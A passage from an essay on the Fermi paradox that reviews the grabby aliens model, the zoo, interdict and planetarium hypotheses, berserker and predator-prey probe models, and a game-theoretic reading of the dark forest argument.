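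Berezin (2019), in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, later proposed instead that competing agents gather so much matter in one place that it collapses into a black hole. He reasons that matter stored in a single sphere takes the fewest resources to defend. That seems a poor reason to keep adding matter until the sphere collapses, and the collapse would come too late to save any living planet already added to it.

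### Living ahead of the frontier

An intact Earth is consistent with the existence of machines that consume living planets, provided they have not arrived yet. There is a selection effect, because a species can evolve only on a planet that the machines have not consumed, so every new species would find its own planet untouched. *Too Early?* (2005) observes that any theory of how life spreads must leave a large region that intelligent life has not yet filled.

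The empty sky is harder to explain, because light travels faster than the machines and we might see them coming. Suppose an expansion starts D light years away and its frontier moves at a fraction β of light speed. The first light from it arrives after D years and the frontier arrives after D/β years, so the warning time in years is

D/β − D = D(1/β − 1)

For an expansion that starts 100 million light years away, ignoring the slight stretching of space on the way, the results are as follows.

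| Speed of the frontier | Arrives after | Visible before arrival for | Share of expansions still on their way when we see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1 billion years | 900 million years | 99.9% |
| 50% | 200 million years | 100 million years | 87.5% |
| 90% | 111 million years | 11 million years | 27% |
| 99% | 101 million years | 1 million years | 3% |

Eleven million years is much longer than our species has existed but only about 0.25% of Earth's history. A planet in the path of such a frontier would have an empty sky for nearly all its existence.

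The last column of the table shows the selection effect. Light from an expansion that began t years ago has reached us if the expansion started within t light years. Its frontier, moving at a fraction β of light speed, has reached us if it started within βt light years. If the starting points are evenly spread through space, the frontier has already arrived from a fraction β³ of the expansions whose light has reached us. At 90% of light speed, that is 73%, and in those cases nobody would be here to look. We could see the remaining 27%. Fast expansion can therefore be common and still rarely seen, whereas slow expansion should be easy to see.

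### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses this selection effect to estimate how common expanding civilisations are. It defines a "grabby" civilisation as one that spreads at a constant speed, visibly changes the region it controls, and keeps that region unless another grabby civilisation takes it. New grabby civilisations can begin only in regions that no other grabby civilisation has reached.

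The model is meant to solve a puzzle about time. Before a planet can produce a technological species, life there may have to pass several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than the planet stays habitable. With n such steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. Biologists use the same formula for cancer, which typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a technological species.

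About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about 2,000. If their planets remain habitable, nearly all technological species should appear in the distant future, which makes humanity strangely early. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, we are in roughly the earliest tenth according to the calculation with six steps. Hanson and colleagues propose that we are early because grabby civilisations impose a deadline. Any species that arises in unoccupied space must do so before those civilisations fill the universe.

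The model has three parameters: how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time, how often such civilisations appear overall, and how fast they spread.

Earth's history can be used to estimate n, the number of hard steps. If life passes all n steps within the time available, each step takes the same amount of time on average, however much the steps differ in difficulty, and the average time left over at the end is equally long. Earth's window for complex life is about 5.4 billion years, so each interval should last about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life, which gives n ≈ 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which gives n ≈ 12.5. After allowing for steps before or after Earth's history and for the difference between one planet and a large region, Hanson and colleagues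 use a middle value of 6 and a plausible range of 3 to 12.

The estimate of how often grabby civilisations appear treats the present date as a typical time for one to begin. It assumes that our place in the order in which these civilisations begin is equally likely to be anywhere from first to last. The present date can be used this way even if we never become grabby ourselves, just as a visitor to a strange planet could judge its gravity by working out how high she could jump, without actually jumping.

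We can use what we see in the sky to estimate how fast grabby civilisations expand. They should control between a third and a half of the universe by the time a typical new one begins, and most of the regions we could see would look much larger than the full Moon. We see no such regions, so the frontiers probably move fast enough for the selection effect to hide them. The evidence counts heavily against speeds below about a third of light speed, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that the true speed is more than half of light speed.

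They give detailed results for two combinations of these parameters. The ranges in the first two rows cover the middle half of the simulated civilisations.

| | Half light speed, n = 6 | Three quarters of light speed, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of origin, after the Big Bang | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years |
| Time from origin to first meeting | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
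| Share that can already see another when they begin | at least 75% | between 25% and 75% |

Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each grabby civilisation would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Only about one galaxy in a million would produce one, so the nearest would probably be far outside the Milky Way.

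The results also give little hope of finding quieter neighbours. If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, we could expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 became grabby. We could expect one to be active now only if the figure were below one in 10 million, even assuming that quiet civilisations last for a million years. If becoming grabby were that rare, our own chance of spreading through the universe would presumably be tiny too.

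### Doubts about the model

The model works whether or not grabby civilisations destroy life. A civilisation that rebuilt every star around a living planet but kept the planet as a nature reserve would still count as grabby, because anyone who evolved there could see that the sky was not empty. If the model is right, it is evidence for loud expansion, but it does not settle whether living planets end up as raw material.

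The earliness puzzle has other possible solutions. Small stars last longest, but their planets may lose their atmospheres, suffer violent flares or always keep one side facing the star. If few of those planets can support advanced life, we are not so early. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems would have to rule out nearly all such planets, and that life might develop very differently than it did on Earth, for example on a world covered by ocean. Nobody knows whether life can develop that way. The puzzle also depends on the disputed assumption that we should be typical of a group that includes observers trillions of years from now.

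The model also simplifies by giving every frontier the same constant speed and spreading starting points evenly through space, although galaxies cluster on scales below about 100 million light years. Hanson and colleagues accept that the model is less accurate at those distances, and that its formula for how often civilisations appear fits poorly if humanity is among the earliest. Parts of a real civilisation might also stop expanding or die out, leaving gaps where new species could arise.

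*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* criticises the assumption that expansion is easy to see. It accepts that the difficulty of the evolutionary steps and the share of civilisations that expand limit how densely expanding civilisations can be spread through space. But if expansion can be quiet, the absence of visible signs is evidence only against expansion that is easy to see.

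Hanson and colleagues considered a milder version of this possibility, in which the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed from a distance but would be obvious from inside. Their model would still work, but we could no longer infer from the sky how fast the frontiers move. Slower speeds would then be possible, and the researchers suggest that astronomers look for long, faint circular borders where a changed region meets an unchanged one. If the machines are so inconspicuous that we could live among them without noticing, the method fails, because we could learn nothing from the date humans appeared about how long unclaimed space lasts.

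## Living planets left alone for study or preservation

A machine civilisation that could break up a living planet for its materials might gain more by leaving it alone. Several writers explain the Fermi paradox by suggesting that other civilisations reached our part of the Galaxy long ago and deliberately avoid Earth, to protect or study it. These civilisations would also have to hide anything they had built within range of our telescopes.

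### Ball's zoo hypothesis

In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), intelligent races observe younger ones without interfering, as Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) recounts. The astronomer John Ball turned the idea into a scientific proposal in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). He suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and that we do not meet it because "they have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo".

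Ball started from differences in power, and expected strong civilisations to eventually destroy, tame or absorb weak ones. The science news site IFLScience quotes his conclusion that only the most advanced civilisations matter, because they are "in some sense, in control of the universe". They could take Earth or talk to us whenever they liked, so if they exist and have done neither, they have presumably chosen not to.

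Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, quotes Ball's prediction that our searches will always fail, because the others "do not want to be found" and their technology is good enough to keep them hidden. Ball thought this pessimistic and psychologically unpleasant, and would rather have believed that others wanted to get in touch. He liked the laboratory hypothesis even less, calling it "morbid and grotesque", according to IFLScience. In this variant, Earth is the site of an experiment and we are its subjects. It explains less than the zoo hypothesis does, because experimenters would have a reason to tamper with life on Earth, and nothing in the history of that life seems to require outside interference to explain it.

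Ćirković's *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) lists ethics, prudence and practicality as possible motives for keeping a zoo. The ethical motive is open to dispute. The science fiction writer James Cambias, whose objections appear in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024), thinks that a visitor who says hello and leaves when asked treats us as equals, whereas a hidden observer treats us like bacteria. A reader of the site replied that even friendly contact can do harm, because people on both sides will try to exploit any advantage it brings. If two humans disagree about what is ethical here, ethics is a weak guarantee that every alien civilisation would stay hidden.

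### Fogg's interdict hypothesis

In 1987 Martyn Fogg proposed a version with a longer history and a more practical motive. He called it the interdict, or prohibition, hypothesis.

In Fogg's account, the first civilisations fill the Galaxy early, perhaps before the Solar System exists. Ćirković cites estimates that Earth-like planets began to form more than 9 billion years ago and have a median age of 6.4 billion years, compared with about 4.5 billion for Earth. If a new planet usually takes as long as Earth did to produce technology, the first civilisations appeared at least 4.5 billion years ago, around the time the Sun formed, and their probes could have spread throughout the Galaxy within a few million years.

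Once every useful star in the Galaxy has an owner, a civilisation can expand only by taking territory from a neighbour that may be just as strong, so civilisations settle into stable borders and talk to each other instead. A message takes up to 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, but a billion years is long enough for 5,000 exchanges between opposite edges. That leaves plenty of time to agree on a common policy, which could include a rule that planets with native life are off limits.

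The reason for the rule is that new knowledge is scarce for a civilisation that owns many stars, and inhabited planets are among the few places where it can still find any. Such a civilisation has plenty of matter and energy, and iron from one star system is the same as iron from another. The laws of physics are also the same everywhere, so once one civilisation has worked them out, others can copy the results with little effort. But nobody can predict how a separate history of life will go, because it depends on billions of years of accidents.

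A machine civilisation could leave a living planet alone without caring about the life on it. Even the indifferent agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model should leave a region alone if it values what it learns by watching more than the material there. In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane similarly identifies information and survival as the two things an advanced civilisation would pursue whatever its final aims.

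This explanation is weakest for the period before life on Earth began. If civilisations had already filled the Galaxy when the Sun formed, they had to leave the young Earth alone for the roughly 400 million years in which it was habitable but had no life to study. If they valued new biospheres, they might have reserved it in advance, as a botanist might fence off bare ground to see what grows. But they would have had to reserve every other promising planet too, and most of those may never produce life.

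### Why interference would spoil the source

A machine civilisation might leave living planets alone to learn how often evolution produces eyes, or minds capable of science. Each planet is an independent trial only if nothing passes between it and the others. If a probe leaked microbes onto Earth, or a radio message taught us alien mathematics, part of our history would be copied from the civilisation's own and could no longer count as separate evidence.

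Statisticians have a formula for the loss. If the histories of k planets have an average correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average outcome they are worth only as much as this number of independent planets:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1 between them, 1,000 planets provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. A little contamination on every planet would therefore reduce the keepers' effective sample by 99%, and they could not repair the damage, because each planet's history happens only once.

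Before Earth had astronomers, a civilisation preserving it only had to leave the planet undisturbed, and could have mined the asteroids openly. Once a species builds telescopes, seeing another civilisation could change its history, so the civilisation preserving it must also hide. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) describes the physicist Amri Wandel's suggestion that alien civilisations may care mainly about technological species, in which case they would need to avoid interfering for only a few hundred or a few thousand years. That makes hiding easier, but they would still have had to refrain from settling Earth for billions of years before that.

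A machine civilisation that wants to learn from living planets might still interfere with them, since scientists experiment as well as observe. If it had thousands of living planets, it might interfere with some and leave the rest alone as controls. Earth could be one of the controls, but the wish for knowledge would not then protect living planets in general.

### Learning from a distance

A civilisation that wants only information might never need to come here. Lampton (2013), in *Information-driven societies and Fermi's paradox*, questions the assumption that advanced civilisations would need fleets of starships or self-replicating probes to explore the Galaxy. If their remote sensing becomes good enough, and they want information rather than conquest or trade, they have no need to travel, and the lack of visitors is not puzzling. The Occasional Informationist's *The Fermi paradox and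 the information society* (2014) summarises the proposal as a transition that all advanced civilisations may go through, as ours seems to be doing now.

Diffraction limits how much detail anyone can see from far away. To separate details of size s at a distance L, in light of wavelength λ, a telescope or linked array must be about 1.22 λL/s wide. The widths below are for green light and a planet 100 light years away.

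| Smallest detail visible | Width of the array |
|---|---|
| 1 kilometre | 580,000 km, or one and a half times the distance to the Moon |
| 1 metre | 580 million km, or about four times the distance to the Sun |
| 1 micrometre, the size of a microbe | about 60 light years |

An advanced civilisation might well build the first two. But for most of Earth's history all life was microscopic, and distant observers could have detected its effect on the atmosphere without being able to study the organisms, because even a perfect telescope cannot see inside a rock or a cell. Curious observers would therefore have had good reason to send at least one small probe.

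In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, the planetary scientist Crawford (2026) expects that humans may eventually have to do the same, because telescopes alone may not settle whether a nearby planet has life or technology. He notes that Earth's biosphere has been observable for billions of years, yet we have no evidence that anyone came to investigate.

Lampton's proposal also has to hold for every civilisation. One that wanted territory or materials would still travel.

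### "The zoo hypothesis or nothing"

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations*, argue by elimination that the answer is "the Zoo Hypothesis or nothing". They conclude that technological civilisations either exist and deliberately hide from us, or are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy.

According to Centauri Dreams, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch reject the rival explanations. Like Hart, they hold that interstellar travel is feasible and that there has been ample time for it. They also reject the idea that civilisations are too short-lived, because this would have to be true of every civilisation. They find it implausible that Earth spent four billion years in one of the parts of the Galaxy that some settlement models leave unvisited.

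Their case against explanations based on alien psychology is a statistical version of Hart's. Traits such as the urge to settle other stars presumably vary between civilisations, so the more civilisations there have been, the more of them should be strongly expansionist, yet we see none of these. For example, if each civilisation independently has a 1% chance of expanding visibly, the chance that none does is 90% with 10 civilisations, 37% with 100 and 0.004% with 1,000.

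The zoo hypothesis has the same problem with numbers, since among many independent civilisations we should expect at least one to break the rules. Crawford calls the assumption that they would all behave alike the "monocultural fallacy", a term he takes from Jason Wright and colleagues. *Spatio-Temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis* (2011) discusses one possible solution, in which the first civilisation guides all later ones towards a common culture, if it could do so across a whole galaxy. Crawford is not persuaded, and by 2026 he concludes that technological civilisations are probably very rare.

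Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, reach a similar fork by another route. They treat the Galaxy as a fixed number of seats that civilisations occupy and vacate. If λ is the rate at which an empty seat gains a civilisation, divided by the rate at which an occupied seat loses one, then the share of occupied seats settles at

F = λ / (1 + λ)

Nobody knows λ to within many powers of ten. If it is equally likely to fall in any power of ten from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the occupied fraction F has only about a 10% chance of lying between 10% and 90%, so the Galaxy is probably either nearly full or nearly empty. Only something like a zoo could hide a nearly full Galaxy from us. Kipping and Lewis call this explanation "highly contrived", because a single culture could hardly stay unified over such distances when nothing travels faster than light.

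That leaves a nearly empty Galaxy, which could still contain many civilisations. If only one star system in a million were occupied, there would be 300,000 civilisations, and the paradox would remain.

### Answers that are neither

The argument by elimination works only if the list of rival explanations is complete, but several proposals fit neither half of its conclusion. Crawford himself mentioned one in an email quoted in *After all of this time searching for aliens* (2024): other civilisations might exist, but space might be too big for us to expect to observe them.

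*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) offers a mechanism for this possibility. In its models, settlements spread through the Galaxy quickly, but each lasts for a limited time. The Galaxy reaches a steady state in which only some suitable planets are inhabited at any time. In some versions Earth goes unvisited, even though civilisations are neither rare nor hiding. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* similarly suggests that settlement might stop after a finite number of colonies, leaving isolated clusters, or might bypass our region, much as global civilisation has largely bypassed parts of Siberia and the Amazon Basin.

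Crawford and Schulze-Makuch reasonably reply that a permanent gap in settlement around the Sun is hard to believe, because the Sun orbits the Galaxy about every 236 million years and has kept changing neighbours over some 19 orbits. But the gap need only be recent if an earlier settlement could have died out here without leaving traces we would have noticed. This is harder to argue for self-replicating probes, which could outlast any settlement.

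Machines could also be present without hiding. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* proposes a quiet expansion in which our ignorance of the machines is only a side effect. Garrett's civilisations that outgrow any technology we could recognise are another example. Civilisations might also hide from everyone out of fear, which fits the words "deliberately hiding" but is unrelated to a zoo.

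So the elimination is a good argument against civilisations that are both common and conspicuous. It has much less force against quiet ones.

### A bet and fifty years of observations

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch disagree about which half of their conclusion is true. Crawford thinks it more likely that nobody is there, while Schulze-Makuch favours the zoo hypothesis. He told Universe Today that he could not believe humanity was so rare, and that several lines of evidence supported some reports of unidentified objects in the sky. He has bet Crawford a bottle of whiskey that proof of extraterrestrial intelligence will arrive within 15 years.

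Crawford discounts the sightings for three reasons. An unexplained object is not necessarily alien, no persuasive evidence links such objects to aliens, and regular visits today would imply a crowded Galaxy, of which there is no other sign.

According to their joint paper, which allows more time than the bet, humanity may be able to distinguish between the zoo and an empty Galaxy within half a century if it commits strongly to exploring space. These are the main observations they and Crawford have proposed, with what we would expect to find under each answer.

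| Observation | If technological life is very rare | If keepers are hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Gases in the atmospheres of many planets | Few living planets, or many with no technology | Many living planets, with technology suspiciously absent |
| Waste heat from other stars | None | Perhaps some, because heat is hard to hide |
| Artefacts in the Solar System | None | Perhaps some, if the keepers make mistakes |
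| Artificial dust in lunar soil | Almost none | Some, drifting in from other stars |

Evidence from atmospheres may not settle the matter. Crawford points out that a planet like Earth could in principle produce technological species dozens of times in a billion years, so a Galaxy full of rich biospheres and no technology would look suspicious. But we would see the same thing if a Great Filter kept complex life from developing technology.

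Dust has the advantage of preserving evidence of past civilisations. If one civilisation arises in the Galaxy every year and lasts 1,000 years, only about 1,000 exist now, and the nearest is probably thousands of light years away. Over the Galaxy's history, however, some 10 billion have existed. In the 1990s Alexey Arkhipov proposed that their space debris would drift between the stars and that some would land on the Moon. Even keepers who could turn back every spacecraft might be unable to stop the dust.

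In *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026) calculate that durable grains about 0.3 micrometres in radius could survive between the stars for 100 million to 1 billion years and travel thousands of light years. The Moon has been collecting such grains for about 4 billion years. If a search of one cubic metre of lunar soil found none, it would show that Sun-like stars typically release no more than about a tenth of Earth's mass in long-lived artificial dust.

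This test could detect hidden civilisations, but its threshold is high, at a tenth of Earth's mass, or roughly the mass of Mars, for every Sun-like star. Our entire asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of that mass, so civilisations that only mined asteroids would escape detection. A positive result would be momentous, but it would show only that other civilisations had existed, not that they had deliberately left living planets alone.

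Crawford's 2026 paper also gives a longer timetable. It describes a programme that will take decades and perhaps centuries, because resolving the last ambiguities may require sending probes to other stars.

### Baxter's planetarium

*The Planetarium Hypothesis* (Baxter, 2001) suggests an extreme form of concealment, in which we may live in an artificial universe, a sort of virtual-reality planetarium that makes the sky look empty.

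Baxter used quantum physics and thermodynamics to estimate how much energy this would take. A civilisation with the power of a galaxy could perfectly simulate a world that contains our present civilisation. But a perfect simulation around a connected human culture about 100 light years across would be beyond any conceivable generator. We could spread that far in about 500 years at a tenth of light speed, and a perfect simulation could then no longer contain us.

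The bound applies only to a perfect simulation. Keepers could save energy with a cruder one that our instruments couldn't detect, or they could stop us from spreading. Schulze-Makuch thinks we might never discover a simulation but would eventually discover a zoo.

### Testing a hypothesis that predicts concealment

Ćirković places the zoo, interdict and planetarium hypotheses among the "solipsist" solutions, in which extraterrestrials only appear to be absent. He objects that the zoo and interdict hypotheses make no real testable predictions if the civilisations responsible are powerful enough, and he calls the whole group a "council of despair". Ball had partly conceded this when he described the zoo hypothesis as "falsifiable, but not, in principle, confirmable", since an open visit would refute it but continued silence could not prove it.

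Crawford and Schulze-Makuch claim that if civilisations are common, they must be hiding. Free Astronomy Magazine (2024) objects that absence of evidence cannot reveal anyone's presence. This is true, but the claim is conditional and does not assert that anyone is present.

The objection is decisive if the keepers never make a mistake, because a Galaxy of perfectly hidden civilisations looks exactly like an empty one, and no observation can change the odds between them. We can only compare how plausible the two explanations were to begin with. The zoo requires other civilisations, a shared policy and flawless concealment, while the empty Galaxy requires only one very unlikely step on the way to technology.

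Schulze-Makuch defends a version of the zoo hypothesis in which the keepers make mistakes. He expects that they will have accidents, that our sensors will improve, and that we will eventually see their home worlds. This version departs from Ball's prediction, but evidence can count against it. If such a zoo had an even chance of being exposed in any 15-year period, 50 years of careful searching without success would cut the odds that it exists by a factor of ten.

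The speed of light makes mistakes more likely. Suppose the keepers began hiding their distant works when humans invented the telescope, a little over 400 years ago. News of the telescope would take D years to reach a star D light years away, and the altered view would take another D years to reach us, so by now we would see the change only within about 200 light years. Even if the keepers had started when humans took up farming, about 12,000 years ago, they would have hidden only the nearest 6,000 light years of a Galaxy 100,000 light years wide. They would have to foresee our telescopes long before we had any, or stay inconspicuous all the time.

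Cambias doubts that a civilisation running a zoo across interstellar distances could stay inconspicuous. It must use a great deal of energy and give off heat, and the farther away it lives, the more energy it needs to reach us. It must also mark the zoo's borders to keep other travellers out, and we might notice the markers.

These are good objections to a zoo run by an empire, but a machine could watch a planet using very little power. A one-kilowatt probe on a kilometre-wide asteroid in the middle of the asteroid belt would add less than a thousandth of a percent to the heat the asteroid already gives off from absorbed sunlight. Such a small probe might not be able to keep everyone else away from the planet, though.

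*The Sustainability Solution* suggests that the zoo hypothesis might remain undecided until humans begin to explore other stars. A civilisation hiding from us might be able to disguise the light that reaches us from an inhabited planet, but it would find it much harder to disguise the planet from a probe in orbit around it.

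## Living planets watched or destroyed as a danger

A civilisation that studies a living planet may come to fear it. Life there could one day produce a species with starships and weapons, which would rival the watchers in Ball's zoo hypothesis. Some writers explain the Fermi paradox by supposing that someone in the Galaxy destroys living planets or young civilisations, either on sight or after watching them for as long as it seems safe. In this explanation, we see no other civilisations because they die or hide before anyone can notice them.

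### What there is to fear

Life on a planet might harm machines that landed there, but few writers have considered this danger. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, recall the end of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, in which Earth's microbes defeat the Martians. They think such an outcome rather unlikely, and Wells's Martians were living creatures rather than machines. Microbes do corrode metal and clog equipment on Earth, but a machine can avoid them by staying on an asteroid. That is far easier than sterilising a planet, so contamination is a better reason to keep away than to attack.

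Most of the literature is about the fear that a biosphere will eventually produce a rival. Baum and colleagues add that a new civilisation might endanger other civilisations. They distinguish selfish civilisations, which value only their own lives and welfare, from universalist ones, which value these equally wherever they occur. A universalist that valued civilisations for their own sake would normally want ours to survive. But it might notice how many species humans have wiped out while spreading across Earth, and conclude that we would do the same to other civilisations. It might then destroy us to protect them if it doubted that we could change.

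A civilisation that saw others as a danger would have a reason to attack early, because they become harder to destroy as they expand. Baum and colleagues suggest that we may just be entering the dangerous period, since our greenhouse gases are changing the spectrum of Earth's light, which distant astronomers could measure. They don't estimate how likely such an attack is.

Suppose a universalist gives every civilisation equal weight and thinks we have a probability p of destroying n others. Destroying us would, on average, save more civilisations than it destroyed if pn were greater than 1. The probability would have to be above 10% if ten others were at risk, but only above 0.1% if 1,000 were. The argument is therefore strongest in a crowded Galaxy, but then we also need to explain why we can't see any of the protected civilisations. A planet of microbes would be in little danger from such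 a universalist, which could check on it now and then.

### Berserkers

In *The Great Silence* (1983), the astronomer and science fiction writer David Brin reviewed explanations for the Fermi paradox, including one he called "deadly probes". These self-replicating probes destroy life or civilisations wherever they find them. Many writers call them berserkers, after the machines in Fred Saberhagen's stories. *Xenology*, an essay on Brin's website, suggests that a civilisation might release them by accident.

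In Brin's scenario, the probes spread through the Galaxy and kill each new civilisation shortly after it discovers radio. No civilisation survives long enough to send many signals, settle other planets or build a defence. Brin thought this was consistent with everything we observe. The Galaxy would be silent even if life were common and interstellar travel easy. He also pointed out that it "need only happen once". One successful launch of berserkers could silence every later civilisation, whereas the zoo hypothesis depends on every civilisation keeping to the same policy.

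How well this fits our existence depends on what provokes the probes. If they destroyed all life, Earth's would probably not have lasted for four billion years. If they attack only after detecting radio transmissions, Earth could have provoked them for only about a century. A probe that detected our first powerful transmissions, from around 1930, and then travelled here at a tenth of light speed would have arrived by now only if it had started within about nine light years. But if berserkers had copied themselves into every star system, as Tipler's probes would, the nearest would have detected our transmissions within hours.

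In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) questions why probes built to destroy would do nothing else. If settling the systems they visit takes few resources, it would give them more probes for the hunt and deny the material to competitors. They would lose little by settling, as long as they could hide where they came from. But such berserkers would closely resemble the machines that use living planets as raw material. They would probably rebuild asteroid belts and alter stars, so Earth would have to be in a region they had not yet reached.

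The makers of berserker probes could have reasons to limit how many exist. Each new copy is another chance for an error that turns the probes against their makers, and probes that left visible structures around every star would warn the civilisations they were meant to destroy. The limit might not last, because any probes that lost it through copying errors would soon outnumber the rest.

Other civilisations might also try to stop self-replicating probes. IFLScience's *The Berserker Hypothesis* describes the view that prudent civilisations would avoid building such probes and destroy any they found. However, searching billions of star systems takes a great many probes, and letting them copy themselves takes the fewest resources. A civilisation about to launch its own first replicators would also be an obvious target, so the civilisations trying to stop the probes could end up acting much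 like the berserkers.

### Probes that prey on other probes

Predatory probes could also arise without anyone designing them. If a copying error stopped a probe from recognising others of its kind, the probe might break them up for material, since a finished probe contains everything needed to build another. In 2005, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand discussed the possibility that such predators keep the number of probes too low for us to notice any.

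Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use to model animals such as foxes and rabbits. For R thousand prey probes and P thousand predators around one star, the equations are

dR/dt = b_R R(1 − R/K) − d_R RP

dP/dt = b_P RP − d_P P

Here b_R is the rate at which prey copy themselves, K is the number of prey the system can support, and d_R measures how quickly predators consume them. The predators grow at a rate b_P for each thousand prey available and break down at a rate d_P. In this model, predators can copy themselves only by consuming prey.

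If the star can support any number of prey probes, the predator and prey populations rise and fall in turn. With the values Forgan chose, each cycle takes 8.6 million years. If the star can support at most 20,000 prey (K = 20), the swings die away and the populations settle at 1,000 prey and about 430 predators. Predation keeps the number of prey 95% below the maximum, but more than 1,400 probes in total remain around a single star.

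Forgan then linked 500 stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the Galaxy, and let both kinds of probe travel between neighbours. The populations settled down again, but took 200 to 400 million years to do so when very few probes travelled. When the stars differed in how fast prey could copy themselves, the totals kept fluctuating. Humans have been searching for less than a century, so they would see only one moment in these cycles. But in every version many prey survived across the network, and Forgan concludes that the idea is at best a weak answer to the Fermi paradox. The rates are guesses, so the exact numbers mean little.

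Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that the comparison with foxes is misleading. A fox starves without rabbits, but a predator probe could still mine asteroids. They let predators copy themselves from raw material at a rate a, and let a small share m of the prey mutate into predators. In Forgan's notation, and with no limit on numbers, the equations become

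dR/dt = b_R R − d_R RP − mR

dP/dt = b_P RP + (a − d_P)P + mR

If a is greater than d_P, the predators keep multiplying even after they have consumed all the prey. The original probes die out and the mutants spread through the Galaxy about as fast as the originals would have, even if the mutation occurs only once. The mutants may later produce predators of their own, which replace them in the same way.

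This supports Hanson's objection, because a hunter that also uses raw material will outgrow one that doesn't. Predators could limit the total number of probes only if they consumed nothing but other probes. Chen and colleagues think this might happen if designers made a probe's ability to gather material depend on its ability to recognise its own kind, since a single mutation could then damage both. They advise anyone who wants to fill the Galaxy to keep the two systems separate. A fault in a safety feature might reduce the number of probes, but only if every line of probes had a similar fault.

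### The dark forest, premise by premise

Berserkers leave few or no other civilisations alive, whereas the dark forest could contain many, all keeping quiet. The name "dark forest" comes from a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, in which a character compares civilisations to armed hunters who creep through a forest and shoot anyone they find. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, Lane (2025) sets out the reasoning as three propositions, about suspicion, sudden progress and the advantage of striking first. The novel starts from two further assumptions, about survival and scarcity.

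The argument assumes that every civilisation puts survival first. Most civilisations would want to survive, because survival helps them achieve their other goals, but they might not put it above everything else, just as people accept small risks to their lives every day. A civilisation that expected to last for billions of years might be more careful. Lane suggests it could treat a danger a million years away much as we would treat one a century away.

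The novel also assumes that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same, so they all compete for it. Lane leaves this out because he thinks that bringing materials from another star would cost more than producing them at home. In his version, fear is enough to cause an attack. This avoids assuming endless growth, but it also removes one reason to expect conflict.

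The "chain of suspicion" begins because neither civilisation knows what the other intends, or what the other thinks it intends. Talking may not help, because a civilisation 50 light years away would wait a century for a reply, which it might misunderstand, and its question would reveal where it lives. Rivals on Earth often learn to cooperate through tit-for-tat, answering good with good and harm with harm, but Lane notes that this breaks down when they can't understand each other's responses. Baum and colleagues suggest that aggressive civilisations may tend to destroy themselves and leave the cooperative ones behind, which would be a reason for more trust. But this is only a tendency, and a frightened civilisation would still have to judge whether a particular stranger fits it.

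Because technology can advance suddenly, even a weak civilisation can seem dangerous. Liu's character points out that human technology developed in about 300 years, a tiny fraction of the Galaxy's history. Lane adds that advanced AI would shorten the time further. Someone 100 light years away sees Earth as it was a century ago, and a weapon travelling at a tenth of light speed would take another 1,000 years to get here. By then we would have made 1,100 years of progress beyond what they saw. The prospect of such progress is as good a reason to doubt that a strike would work as it is to strike early.

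The last proposition is that whoever strikes first wins. The victim may not know that the attacker exists until the weapon arrives, and even then may not know where it came from.

### The game behind the forest

Lane cites an analysis in which Shehab Yasser claims that destroying every civilisation one knows of is both a Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimal. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another.

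A simple game shows how much of this is right. Two civilisations, A and B, know about each other, and each chooses whether to attack. An attacker loses c, and a destroyed civilisation loses L, the value of its whole future. If both attack, each has an even chance of striking first and preventing the other's attack. These are A's losses.

| | B holds its fire | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds its fire | 0 | L |
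| A attacks | c | c + L/2 |

If A expects an attack, it should attack too, as long as c is less than half of L. Mutual attack is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as Yasser says. Mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, because a civilisation in no danger would only waste c by attacking. Restraint is better for both sides, so mutual attack is not Pareto optimal, but neither side can be sure the other will choose restraint.

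Very little doubt is needed to spoil the peace. If A thinks there is a probability h that B will attack, it does better by attacking whenever

h > 2c/L

If being destroyed is 1,000 times as bad for A as launching an attack, A should attack as soon as h exceeds 0.2%. The dark forest argument is most persuasive here, because it is hard to imagine being 99.8% sure of an alien civilisation's good intentions.

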